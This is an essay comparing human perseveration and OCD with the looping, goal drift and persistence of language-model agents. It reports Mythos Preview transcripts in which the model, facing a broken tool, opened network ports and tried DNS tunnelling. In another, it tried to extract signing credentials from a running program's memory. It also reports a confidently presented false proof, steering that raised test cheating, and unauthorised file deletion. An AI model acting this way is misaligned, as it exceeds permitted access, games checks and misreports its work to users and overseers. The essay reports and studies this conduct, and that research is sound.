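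Schulz and Scheuber describe how to run a full devaluation experiment on a language-model agent. Developers would train two identical copies, one briefly and one at length, to give particular responses to particular cues, with each response earning a particular outcome. They would then devalue one outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase of training or by telling the copies that the outcome was worthless, and test both copies without feedback. They would also test whether the copies knew what each response earned.

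The most informative step would be to silence the pathway inside the network that links cues directly to responses. This should make the agent sensitive to the devaluation again if excessive habit caused the persistence, but not if weak goal-directed control did. Schulz and Scheuber give this step the most weight because a language model's training text describes habits, so the model might persist after long training merely because people in that text do. Silencing the pathway avoids this problem because it changes the network and leaves the text the same. However, researchers can do this only if they can find separate pathways for habits and goals, which a language model may not have.

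Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Only three tested a theory of a human condition against its rivals. Those three concerned depression, learned helplessness and disorganised speech in psychosis, so none tested the habit theory of compulsion, and Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment themselves.

### Returning from a temporary goal

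The closest equivalent to a devaluation test for language models comes from research on *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Much of this research examines whether outside pressure can make an agent abandon its goal. Some of it also gives the agent a temporary goal and tests whether the agent stops pursuing it once it has served its purpose.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but the agent was supposed to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. After that, it was supposed to buy low-emission stocks and sell the polluting ones it had collected. The agent had to check the fund's size itself to know when to switch.

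All four models drifted more when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, including those with a 64-round profit phase. The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always bought the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer.

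Longer practice has a similar effect in overtrained rats, but here the practice did not change the models' weights. To find out what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift grew with the amount of nonsense. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier replies, much as Gumaan's small models copied failed calls. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

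The models' statements about their goals also complicate a comparison with habit. Arike and colleagues asked each model what goal it was following after runs that combined the profit phase with messages urging the agent to keep pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. A person with a habit can usually say what they ought to be doing. GPT-4o mini behaved more as if the temporary goal had become its actual goal, unless its answer also copied the pattern in the record.

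*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, though these too now have successors. It reversed the goals, so the agent had to reduce emissions first and then return to pursuing profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most then followed the profit goal fairly closely, the main exceptions being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The task became harder when the models took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already failed to switch back. After a 32-round emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten rounds. The others usually named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old stocks.

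This resembles a patient who knows the rule but doesn't follow it, though part of the cause may simply be a misunderstanding of what the goal covers. In a related experiment, GPT-5-mini kept unsuitable stocks until the instructions stated explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. It then consistently applied the goal to the whole budget. The model had apparently taken the goal to cover only new purchases, much as some of Vázquez-Millán's students had misunderstood what the crisis meant for their gold.

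One of Menon and colleagues' tests comes closer to a devaluation. After the models had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they edited the instructions at the top of the context to make the goal minimising emissions. They did not announce the change, and they left the record of the first 15 rounds in place. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal straight away. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

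Reasoning also helped some models to sort cards, but the failures here have several possible causes. The models may not have detected an unannounced edit thousands of words back, or may have detected it but given more weight to the long record of profit-seeking. Other messages also urged them to favour profit over emissions throughout the last ten rounds. Announcing the change at the end of the context, and leaving out this pressure in some runs, would separate these explanations.

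### When nobody knows what the agent values

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, then tells it that nobody needs the feature any more, and the agent keeps fixing the code. The agent may not have taken in the message. It may have a habit, so that a failing test triggers another attempt at a repair regardless of the repair's value. Or it may still be pursuing a goal that the message did not devalue. If training rewarded the agent whenever all the tests passed, it may be working to pass tests, and the user's message does not make passing them less valuable to it.

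The researcher can check the first possibility by asking the agent what the user now wants, although an agent that answers correctly may still not act on what it knows. To tell the other two apart, the researcher has to devalue the outcome the agent is actually pursuing. This is easy in the rat experiment, because the experimenter chose a hungry animal and knows it wants food. Developers choose the rewards in training, but an agent can earn every reward while learning to pursue something else, as happened in CoinRun.

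Developers can still test their guesses one at a time. They might tell the agent that the tests no longer count, that the user will delete the code anyway, or that stopping now will earn full marks. If the agent stops after one of these messages, it was probably sensitive to that outcome, although it might also have taken the message as an order to stop. A matching message about an outcome unrelated to the task would help rule this out. If the agent continues regardless, it may be acting out of habit, or it may be working for something the developers have not thought to devalue.

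## Producing a word one knows to be wrong: aphasia, answer thrashing and looping text

In recurrent perseveration, a patient who has just named a key may call a cup "key" while knowing the word is wrong. Language models sometimes do something that looks very similar, working out one answer and writing another. They can also repeat a sentence until they reach their output limit.

### Repeating an earlier word

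Recurrent perseveration is common in aphasia. *The use of cueing to alleviate recurrent verbal perseverations* (Corbett, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph, 2007) cites a study in which 83% of patients with Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with poor comprehension) perseverated at least once during three language tasks. The figure was 50% for patients with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is slow and effortful, and 38% for those with anomic aphasia, who mainly have trouble finding words. Healthy people also perseverate, in about 4% of their responses on neuropsychological tests.

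Corbett and colleagues studied LS, a 71-year-old retired mechanic whose stroke had damaged much of the left side of his brain. He spoke fluently and could repeat what he heard, but he understood little. They tested him on the names of 64 everyday objects. When he repeated each name straight away, he got 96% right and never perseverated. He perseverated on 27% of trials when he had to count aloud for ten seconds before repeating the name, 38% when he read the names aloud, and 39% when he named pictures. He named 8% of the pictures correctly. The words were the same in every task, so his errors depended on how tightly the task specified the word he had to say.

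Patients vary in how much they notice their own errors. Buckingham and Christman (2004), in *Perseveration in Neurogenic Communication Disorders*, write that patients are often startled by their perseverations and realise the error only after making it. Eaton, Marshall and Pring (2010), in *Like déjà vu all over again*, describe two men, RS and TK, with jargon aphasia, a fluent form with many invented words. Both tried to correct themselves when naming single pictures, but neither seemed to monitor his errors in connected speech. RS often made several attempts at one picture without getting any closer to the word. Apparently he could tell that a word was wrong but could not find the right one.

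### A strong past or a weak present

A word that someone has just said normally stays partly active for a while, usually harmlessly. One explanation of perseveration in aphasia is that this leftover activity is too strong or fails to fade. In *Competition between past and present*, Cohen and Dehaene (1998) favoured a different explanation, in which the leftover activity is normal but the damaged language system activates the new word too weakly to overcome it. According to Eaton and colleagues, this is the preferred explanation in most modern theories.

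The main evidence is how intrusions fade. According to Corbett and colleagues, Cohen and Dehaene found that the chance of repeating a word falls exponentially, by about the same proportion with each trial since the patient last said it. This is what one would expect if leftover activity decayed normally. LS's errors followed a similar curve.

A toy version of the competition shows what this evidence can and can't settle. Suppose the old word intrudes whenever

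A · dⁿ > T

where A is its activity when the patient said it, d is the fraction that survives each trial, n is the number of trials since, and T is the activity of the new word. Let d be 0.7. In a healthy speaker with A = 1 and T = 0.9, the old word has already dropped to 0.7 by the next trial, so it never wins. If damage lowers T to 0.3, the old word wins for three trials (0.70, 0.49, 0.34) and loses on the fourth (0.24). But if damage leaves T at 0.9 and triples A, the old word also wins for exactly three trials (2.10, 1.47, 1.03) before it loses (0.72).

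Only the ratio of T to A matters, so we can't tell from the timing of the errors whether the past is too strong or the present too weak. The timing is evidence against a third possibility, that old words hardly fade, because the curve would be much flatter if d were close to 1.

Other evidence favours the explanation that new input is too weak. Buckingham and Christman point out that patients perseverate most on tasks that depend on the damaged system, be it for naming, reading or writing. In computer simulations, researchers have produced similar errors by weakening the connections that carry new input. A shortage of the chemical messenger acetylcholine might have the same effect in the brain, since it would make cells less sensitive to new input and more likely to keep processing old input.

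If the new word is too weak, strengthening it should help, and Corbett and colleagues tried several ways to do this. When they gave LS the first sound of each word, he named 28% of pictures correctly instead of 2%. In reading, the same help reduced perseverations from 62% of his errors to 30%. They also read him unfinished sentences, such as "I ate my dinner with a knife and…" before a picture of a fork. His correct naming rose from 2% to 24%, and perseverations fell from 40% of his errors to 19%.

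Surprisingly, LS did even better when he completed the sentences without seeing a picture. Corbett and colleagues suggest that the picture brought several related words to mind and that he couldn't choose among them. His problem may therefore have been poor control over what he retrieved more than lost knowledge of words.

Misleading sentences also reduced LS's perseverations, but only by causing a different mistake. When the picture did not fit the sentence, he gave the word that completed the sentence on 22% of trials. Cueing is a useful treatment, but its success doesn't show that the new word was the damaged part, because in the toy version raising T helps just as much when the real fault is a high A.

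### Intrusions from long ago

Leftover activity does not easily explain words that return after a long gap. Some of Cohen and Dehaene's patients repeated a word after 11 other trials, and LS did so after as many as 41. One proposal is that related meanings refresh the old word. For example, one patient called a carrot "myralin" and later gave a pumpkin the same invented name.

Eaton and colleagues looked for such links in RS and TK. Over a year they tested both men four times on naming, reading and repeating 40 words. Shared meaning did not explain the long gaps, but each man greatly overused certain consonants. RS produced "catapult", "caterpillar" and variations on them in different contexts. Several of his invented words, including his attempts at "shoe" and "yacht", also began with the same sounds.

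Eaton and colleagues therefore propose two mechanisms. The first is leftover activity, which causes repetition soon after the original word. The second occurs when almost no information about the new word gets through, so the speaker falls back on a default stock of sounds. Some researchers think that overusing these sounds permanently raises their resting activity, making them even more likely to come out. If so, part of RS's perseveration came from a lasting change in his language system, which no break between tests would have removed.

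### Working out 24 and writing 48

A language model can also produce an answer that its own calculation contradicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 calls this *answer thrashing*, because the model goes back and forth between two answers. In the published example, which comes from training, the model had to find the area S of a triangle. It correctly reached

−½ S = −12

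which gives S = 24, but it wrote 48. It then multiplied −12 by −2, got 24, and announced a final answer of 48. After remarking "I keep writing 48 by accident", it corrected itself repeatedly and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final response derived 24 once more and then gave the area as 48.

The likely cause is an error in the answer key. During this kind of training, the developer's software rewards the model when its answer matches a stored one. The stored answer to this problem was 48, so training had made the model more likely to write 48 in response. Anthropic often observed thrashing on problems with incorrect stored answers.

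Anthropic also traced one of the 48s with an *attribution graph*, which links an output to the internal features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can associate with a meaning. The graph led back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. Anthropic then used an *activation oracle*, which describes a model's internal activity in words, on a token from the problem statement. Its descriptions included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

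Both results suggest that the model had memorised 48 as the answer to this problem, since it already favoured the number before any calculation began. However, they come from a single transcript, and tracing a feature's contribution is weaker evidence than removing the feature. A stronger test would be to suppress the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then writes 24.

If the explanation is right, the memorised answer is in the weights and the correct calculation is in the context. This arrangement resembles the stored habit and actively held rule in Morton and Munakata's model of children, and it was missing from Ye's card-sorting test for agents. The language model's next token depends on both the memorised answer and the calculation. The calculation apparently has more influence when the model is multiplying two numbers, so it writes 24, but the memorised answer often has more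 influence when it is stating the answer to the problem.

The model's behavior most resembles aphasia in its failed corrections. Like RS, the model made one attempt after another without settling on the right response, although the right response was already in the text. Most of LS's errors repeated something he had said or heard during the session, whereas the model's preference for 48 came from earlier training. In that respect, 48 is more like RS's "catapult", which kept returning in different contexts.

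In April 2026 Anthropic revised its explanation after finding answer thrashing in a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model thrashed on numbers and also on variable names in code, where it repeatedly tried to write one name and produced another. Wrong answer keys could not explain all of these cases. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to memorised sequences in general, including wrongly rewarded answers.

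Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts and that it was around 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. The model recovers in most cases, but occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer. Emotion-related activity inside the model rises during these episodes and usually subsides when it recovers. Anthropic does not expect thrashing to be common in ordinary use, and it saw no such distressed episodes in the pilot use of Opus 4.6.

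### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and some get stuck repeating the same text. This can happen without any particular memorised answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, all since overtaken by newer ones, in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The models attempted 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school mathematics contest, 20 times each. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word-pieces appeared at least 20 times.

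They varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always writes the most probable token. The table shows how often each model looped at temperature 0.

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
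| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

(The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

Within each family, larger models looped less. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems, apparently because they found the answer more often and then often got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

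The most informative comparison is between QwQ-32B and the two OpenThinker3 models, which learned to reason from text that QwQ-32B wrote. A student model that learned perfectly from its teacher would loop no more often than the teacher does. The smaller student looped more than seven times as often, so the cause must lie in something it failed to learn. The students also looped more than their teacher on a set of 198 difficult science questions.

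Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial path-finding task to find out how imperfect learning produces loops. A path led from a starting point to a junction with five branches, only one of which reached the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal 70% of the time and jumped back to the start 30% of the time. Jumping back is easy to learn, but recognising the right branch from the map is hard.

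A network that can't tell the branches apart does best in training by dividing the 70% equally among them. With n branches and a probability p of going back, each branch gets

(1 − p) / n = 0.7 / 5 = 0.14

while going back keeps its full 0.30. At temperature 0, such a network would return to the start every time it reached the junction, although the training walks usually moved forward from there. The trained network often did get caught in this loop. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing one branch and following it. When the branches were shorter, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

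In a real chain of reasoning, restating a known fact is equivalent to going back to the start. OpenThinker3-1.5B did this on a problem about pairing twelve letters to make two-letter words. It kept repeating that the letters in each word were in alphabetical order, and never got further. Pipis and colleagues took the text from just before the final loop and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

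Loops can also arise when no choice is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the training walks picked a branch at random, returned from each dead end and picked again. The network learned to give the branches nearly equal probabilities, but the small differences tended to favour the same branch each time it returned to the junction. At temperature 0 the network always takes the most probable option, so it went down the favoured branch about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of trials.

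The network's second-ranked branch, which it never chose at temperature 0, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, so the network was not simply copying its last choice. OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern on a problem about numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

### Why more randomness is only a partial fix

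Raising the temperature makes the less probable tokens more likely, so it gives a model a chance of leaving a loop. If an option has probability P at temperature 1, its probability at temperature τ is proportional to

P^(1/τ)

In the first path-finding task, a network that can't distinguish the branches goes back with probability 0.30 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 increases this to about 0.90, because it raises each probability to the fifth power, which greatly exaggerates the differences between them.

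But at temperature 1 the network still gives the right branch a probability of only 0.14, far less than a network that had learned the task would. In a variant whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, Pipis and colleagues found that the network's walks at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's and reached the goal within the length limit only 72% of the time. The OpenThinker3 students likewise stopped looping at high temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

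In the second task, where the network's errors were small, randomness raised accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were no longer than the teacher's. A higher temperature therefore helps most when a model has several good options and keeps picking one of them by a narrow margin, but it cannot supply a step that the model has barely learned.

### How a loop strengthens itself

At the start of a loop, a model's probabilities for the next token look fairly normal. As the text repeats, the probability of another repetition rises, which makes the loop harder to leave. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first path-finding task by making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop between the start and the junction. These examples hardly changed the network's behaviour early in a walk, but once it had gone round several times, its probability of going back climbed towards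 1. Without them, that probability stayed roughly constant.

So few examples are enough because each circuit is strong evidence of an endless loop. Moving from the start to the junction and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary training walk and 1 in an endless loop. For an ideal learner, each circuit therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is an endless loop by 1/0.21, or nearly five. Those odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 2 after four circuits, and reach about 12 to 1 after six. By then, another circuit is the best prediction given the training data.

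Some passages in training text repeat the same words many times. A model that has learned from them will predict more repetition after a few repetitions in its context, even if it produced them itself. This may also help explain why Gumaan's small models repeated failed calls, though in that case a single earlier copy of the call was enough.

Repetition had a comparable effect on LS. When Corbett and colleagues showed him the same pictures several times, perseverations rose from 49% of his errors on the first showing to 71% on later ones. But an earlier word also became less likely to intrude as more trials passed, because activity in the brain fades. A model that stopped for an hour in the middle of a loop would resume with the same text and the same probabilities, since text in a context does not fade with time.

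### Different sources, different remedies

Lingering activity, weights and context can each make a wrong output more likely than the right one. Described this broadly, aphasia, answer thrashing and looping text all involve the same competition between outputs, but so does almost any error. The remedy depends on what weakens the wrong output, which differs among the three.

| Source of the repetition | Does a pause help? | Does starting afresh help? | Remedy it implies |
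|---|---|---|---|
| Lingering activity in the brain | It should, as the activity fades | Not possible, except by waiting | Cue the new word and treat the damaged language skill |
| A sequence memorised in the weights | No | No, if the same problem comes up | Correct the training data and retrain |
| Repeated text in the context | No | Yes | Remove or rewrite the repeated text |

The human evidence is less consistent than it looks in the table row. Some patients perseverate more when items follow one another quickly, but LS did equally badly with no gap and with a five-second gap. A pause probably wouldn't help with RS's default sounds either, if overuse had changed them permanently. Drugs that act on acetylcholine may help block intruding words, which would make sense if the new word is too weak.

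Reasoning loops depend on both the model's weights and its context, so removing the repeated text is not enough to stop them. When Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer back to just before its final loop, the model looped again in all five new attempts. Its teacher model, given the same text, never got stuck. Deleting failed calls did not stop the repetition in Gumaan's small models either.

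Pipis and colleagues suggest changing the training instead, for example by adding short hints at the points in a teacher model's reasoning that are hard for a student model. In the second path-finding task, they altered the training walks to make a branch slightly less likely once the walker had tried it. The resulting network never revisited a branch at temperature 0 and always reached the goal.

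Correcting the answer key and retraining the model should remove cases of answer thrashing like the 48. It would not help with memorised variable names, which involve no wrong key. A quicker remedy, based on the cues that helped LS, might be for the harness to write the first digit of the calculated answer and let the model continue, although this would fail if the model treats "24" as a single token. Trying this would also show whether strengthening the right response works for a model as it did for LS.

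Speech therapists also train patients to catch a perseveration before they say it. The model in Anthropic's example caught its error repeatedly and still gave 48 as the final answer, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The harness would have had to act on the detected error, for instance by taking the answer directly from the calculation.

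## Noticing failure without stopping: error signals in OCD and 847 failed tool calls

On average, the brains of people with OCD respond more strongly to mistakes than other people's do, so a failure to detect mistakes does not seem to explain why they repeat actions. An AI agent can also register failure and carry on. In one transcript of Claude Mythos Preview, internal activity associated with frustration peaked while the first dozen or so commands were failing, yet the model made more than 800 further attempts. To stop, people with OCD and AI agents may therefore need something other than a stronger failure signal.

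### Conflict as a call for more control

Conflict monitoring means detecting that incompatible responses are active at once, which may trigger more control. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposed it because older theories described how the brain concentrates on a task but not how it detects that it needs to concentrate harder.

The standard example is the Stroop task. People see a colour word, such as "red" printed in green ink, and have to name the ink. Reading is so automatic that the response "red" becomes active alongside the correct response, "green". Botvinick and colleagues measured conflict in simulated networks whose competing responses inhibit each other. For two responses with activations a₁ and a₂, and an inhibitory connection of strength 1, the measure comes to

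conflict = a₁ × a₂

If "green" has an activation of 0.9 and "red" has 0.1, the conflict is their product, 0.09. If both have 0.5, it is 0.25. A response that is active alone produces no conflict, however strong it is. With more than two responses, the conflict is the sum of the products for all the pairs, so three responses at 0.5 produce a conflict of 0.75.

Botvinick and colleagues added a unit that computes this measure to three published models of laboratory tasks, without changing the models' settings. In the Stroop model, the unit was most active when the word named a different colour from the ink. Brain scans show a similar pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobes. According to the theory, conflict then strengthens whatever favours the current task, here naming the ink colour. In *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, Kerns,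 Cohen and colleagues later found that cingulate activity during conflict predicted such adjustments.

On this theory, conflict makes a person work harder at the current task but gives them no reason to abandon it. Conflict also need not rise when the task is going badly. If "try again" has an activation of 0.9 and "stop" has 0.1, the conflict is only 0.09, even if the last fifty attempts failed. A conflict monitor detects indecision, so it would miss a person or an agent that persists without hesitation.

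Some language models have shown Stroop interference but little sign of the extra control. The TechRadar article *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* describes a study of two older models. When word and ink disagreed, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words but only 22% in lists of 20, while people stay at around 95% even in very long tests. If conflict had triggered extra control, accuracy should have held steady or improved along the list. But longer lists are also harder to keep track of, which could explain the drop without any fault in control. A small retest in September 2025 found only slight improvements in the newer models of the time, though GPT-5 could do the task perfectly by writing and running code.

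### Other explanations of the error signal

When someone makes a mistake in a fast-response task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage called the *error-related negativity*. It begins at about the time of the wrong response, peaks within roughly a tenth of a second and seems to come mainly from the anterior cingulate.

Conflict monitoring may explain the error signal. People often press a key before they have fully taken in the picture on the screen. The wrong response might then have an activation of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. As the brain finishes processing the picture, both might pass through 0.5, which nearly triples the conflict. Botvinick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had pressed with the wrong hand often began to press with the other before the first movement was over. The signal coincided with this overlap. In another experiment, people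 had to wait two seconds before responding, long enough to settle the competition, and their errors produced no signal.

Researchers disagree about what the signal, or the cingulate, does. Some think the signal reflects the brain comparing the response it made with the one it intended. Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed in 2002 that the signal marks a result worse than expected and helps the cingulate learn to choose better. Others see it as partly an emotional reaction to a mistake. Amitai Shenhav, Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2013 that the cingulate estimates how much control is worth exerting. Nils Kolling and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the cingulate represents the value of leaving the present option to search elsewhere. That proposal bears most directly on giving up a goal, because deciding when to quit requires comparing the goal with the alternatives.

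### A larger error signal in OCD

William Gehring and colleagues reported in 2000 that adults with OCD had a larger error-related negativity than healthy people, and that it was larger in patients with worse symptoms. *The erring brain* (2019) combined 38 studies and confirmed the difference between the groups, but not the link with severity. In tasks with competing responses, the average difference was 0.55 standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, about 71% of patients have a larger signal than the average healthy person, so the two groups overlap a great deal. In tasks without competing responses, the difference was only 0.10, and the analysis found no increase.

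A larger error signal does not necessarily change what people do next. *Increased Error-Related Brain Activity in Pediatric Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Before and After Treatment* compared 18 children and teenagers with OCD with 18 others of similar age. They had to press a left or right key according to an arrow's colour and ignore its direction. The patients had stronger brain responses to errors, but they made about as many errors as the others and slowed down about as much after making one.

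Ten of the patients returned after a course of therapy. Among the eight with complete symptom scores, the average had fallen from 23.4 to 11.5, just below the usual cutoff for OCD. Their error signals were still larger than those of the comparison children. The group was very small, but a larger study of adults, *Overactive Performance Monitoring as an Endophenotype for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), also found that the enlarged signal outlasted successful treatment. According to its *Data Supplement*, 45 patients completed both sessions.

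*Error-related brain activity as a transdiagnostic endophenotype for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that patients' close relatives who do not have OCD also have an enlarged signal. This counts against the idea that compulsions are driven by an error signal that never switches off, as in Pitman's theory and the robot that groomed until its energy ran out. If the signal were enough to cause compulsions, the relatives should have them, and if compulsions depended on it, treated patients should have lost it. The signal may instead mark a vulnerability to OCD and some other conditions, since *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder* lists several studies that found it in generalised anxiety too.

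These experiments measure how people react to pressing the wrong key, which is unlike rewashing clean hands. A person who rewashes may have made no mistake the first time but may lack the sense that the washing worked, and a stronger error signal would not give them that sense.

### Treating the response

In exposure and response prevention, a therapist might ask a patient who fears contamination to touch a door handle and then not wash. The patient repeats such exercises, usually working up to harder ones. The procedure is not designed to make the patient better at detecting errors.

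The timing of improvement suggests the exposure exercises themselves matter. *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder* followed 110 adults and found that their average symptoms stayed the same until just before the first exposure, then fell significantly.

Researchers disagree about why exposure therapy works. According to the habituation account, distress fades when the patient stays with the trigger long enough. According to the expectancy account, the patient predicts something bad, such as unbearable distress, and learns from the exercise that the prediction was wrong. The study of 110 adults found that mistaken predictions about distress were related to how well treatment worked, but its results fit both accounts.

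### A broken tool and an impossible proof

Anthropic described two long failures in its system card for Mythos Preview. In one, the model had to run commands on a computer to answer a simple question, but its tool for doing so was broken and returned nothing.

An empty reply can mean that the command failed or that its output was lost, so trying again was reasonable at first. The model then looked for other ways to get the output. It wrote results into file names, opened network ports and tried to pass data through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. It made 847 attempts in all, and towards the end it repeatedly redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

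Anthropic tracked internal activity associated with several emotions throughout the run. "Frustrated" activity peaked early, while "desperate" activity rose gradually and then fluctuated. "Sorry" activity rose as the model worked on its apology.

A patient with recurrent perseveration repeats one response, whereas this model kept producing new ones. It registered failure and took up alternatives, at least among methods, which are two of the four steps in goal disengagement. Its persistence suggests that the failures did not lower the value of another attempt enough to make it stop.

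The other transcript concerns an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. The model quickly identified that the problem was underspecified but tried to prove the inequality anyway. "Desperate" activity rose and stayed high as the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck", claimed to be giving up and then continued. It eventually settled for a trivial case with the free variables set to zero, and went over this approach 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof.

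Staying with one approach looks more like perseveration than the 847 varied attempts do. But "desperate" activity dropped when the model committed to the trivial case and spiked again only when the model briefly doubted that the approach would succeed, so strong "desperate" activity can't be what sustained all 56 rounds. The activity may have fallen because the model had in effect replaced its goal with an easier one.

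These are two selected examples, so they do not show how common such runs are. Anthropic found that in ordinary use, repeated failure, often together with criticism from the user, was the only consistent cause of negative emotional expression in Mythos Preview. The two transcripts may not represent newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card Anthropic published in May 2026.

### How researchers find "desperate" activity

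At each token, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. An *emotion vector* is a direction in the space of such lists that goes with the concept of a particular emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found vectors for 171 emotion words in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, and calculated

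v(desperate) = average activity in "desperate" stories − average activity across all the emotions

They then removed patterns that also varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. A reading measures how far the model's activity points in the vector's direction. Anthropic used the same method for Mythos Preview.

A high reading does not show that the model feels desperate, and Anthropic does not treat it as evidence for or against experience. The same vector also responds when a user or a character in a story is desperate. The readings also partly reflect what the model is about to write, so when it wrote "desperate hack" in a code comment, some of the activity may have come from producing those words.

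The error-related negativity follows a single wrong response by a fraction of a second, whereas Anthropic averaged the readings from the broken-tool transcript over 2,000 tokens at a time. Neuroscientists at Stanford's Luo Lab consider it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

### Changing the activity to test its effects

Readings from a transcript cannot show whether the activity affected the model's behaviour. To test this in Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues used *steering*, adding a vector to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model worked. They gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers, but for the longest list the test allowed only about a fifth of the time the fastest standard method needed. The model could report that the limit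 was too strict. The numbers in every test list also happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could cheat by using a formula that works only for such lists.

| Vector | Cheating when subtracted | Cheating when added |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | about 5% | about 70% |
| "Calm" | about 65% | about 10% |

(The figures are for the strongest steering in each direction, across all seven tasks.)

In some runs with added "desperate" activity, the model cheated while its writing stayed methodical and unemotional, so the added activity had changed more than the tone of the text.

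This is good evidence that such activity can influence how a model responds to failure, but the experiment measured cheating, not persistence. A model that doesn't cheat may report the problem, or it may keep looking for a legitimate solution that doesn't exist. We therefore can't tell from this result whether less "desperate" activity would have shortened the run of 847 attempts.

Steering had a different effect on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut them off just before that point and let the model continue. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for frustration or paranoia made them less likely and led the model to deliberate more before acting.

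A calm vector reduced cheating in one model, while similar vectors increased destructive actions in another. The models, vectors and behaviours all differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do rule out a simple rule that negative emotion activity makes agents reckless and calm activity makes them careful. In Mythos Preview, stronger "frustrated" activity might even have led the model to stop and think about the broken tool. This is a guess, because Anthropic reported only measurements of that activity from the transcript.

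### Would a better failure signal make agents stop?

The broken-tool transcript suggests that an agent can register failure and still keep trying, since the model described its attempts as desperate and apologised for not being able to answer. In some agents, the internal response to failure may even promote another attempt.

Another Mythos Preview transcript suggests how a model can notice failure without stopping. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign. When it reported this, the user replied that it had signed changes before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. After each error during this search, a feature that Anthropic labels "persist-after-failure" became active. Features for fallback methods and for changing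 approach were active too.

If the feature does what its label suggests, strengthening it would produce more attempts. Anthropic showed that it was active at the right moments, but not that it caused the search. Still, training could plausibly create that causal link. Most training tasks have a solution, so an error is usually a reason to try something else, and training rewards the model for eventually succeeding.

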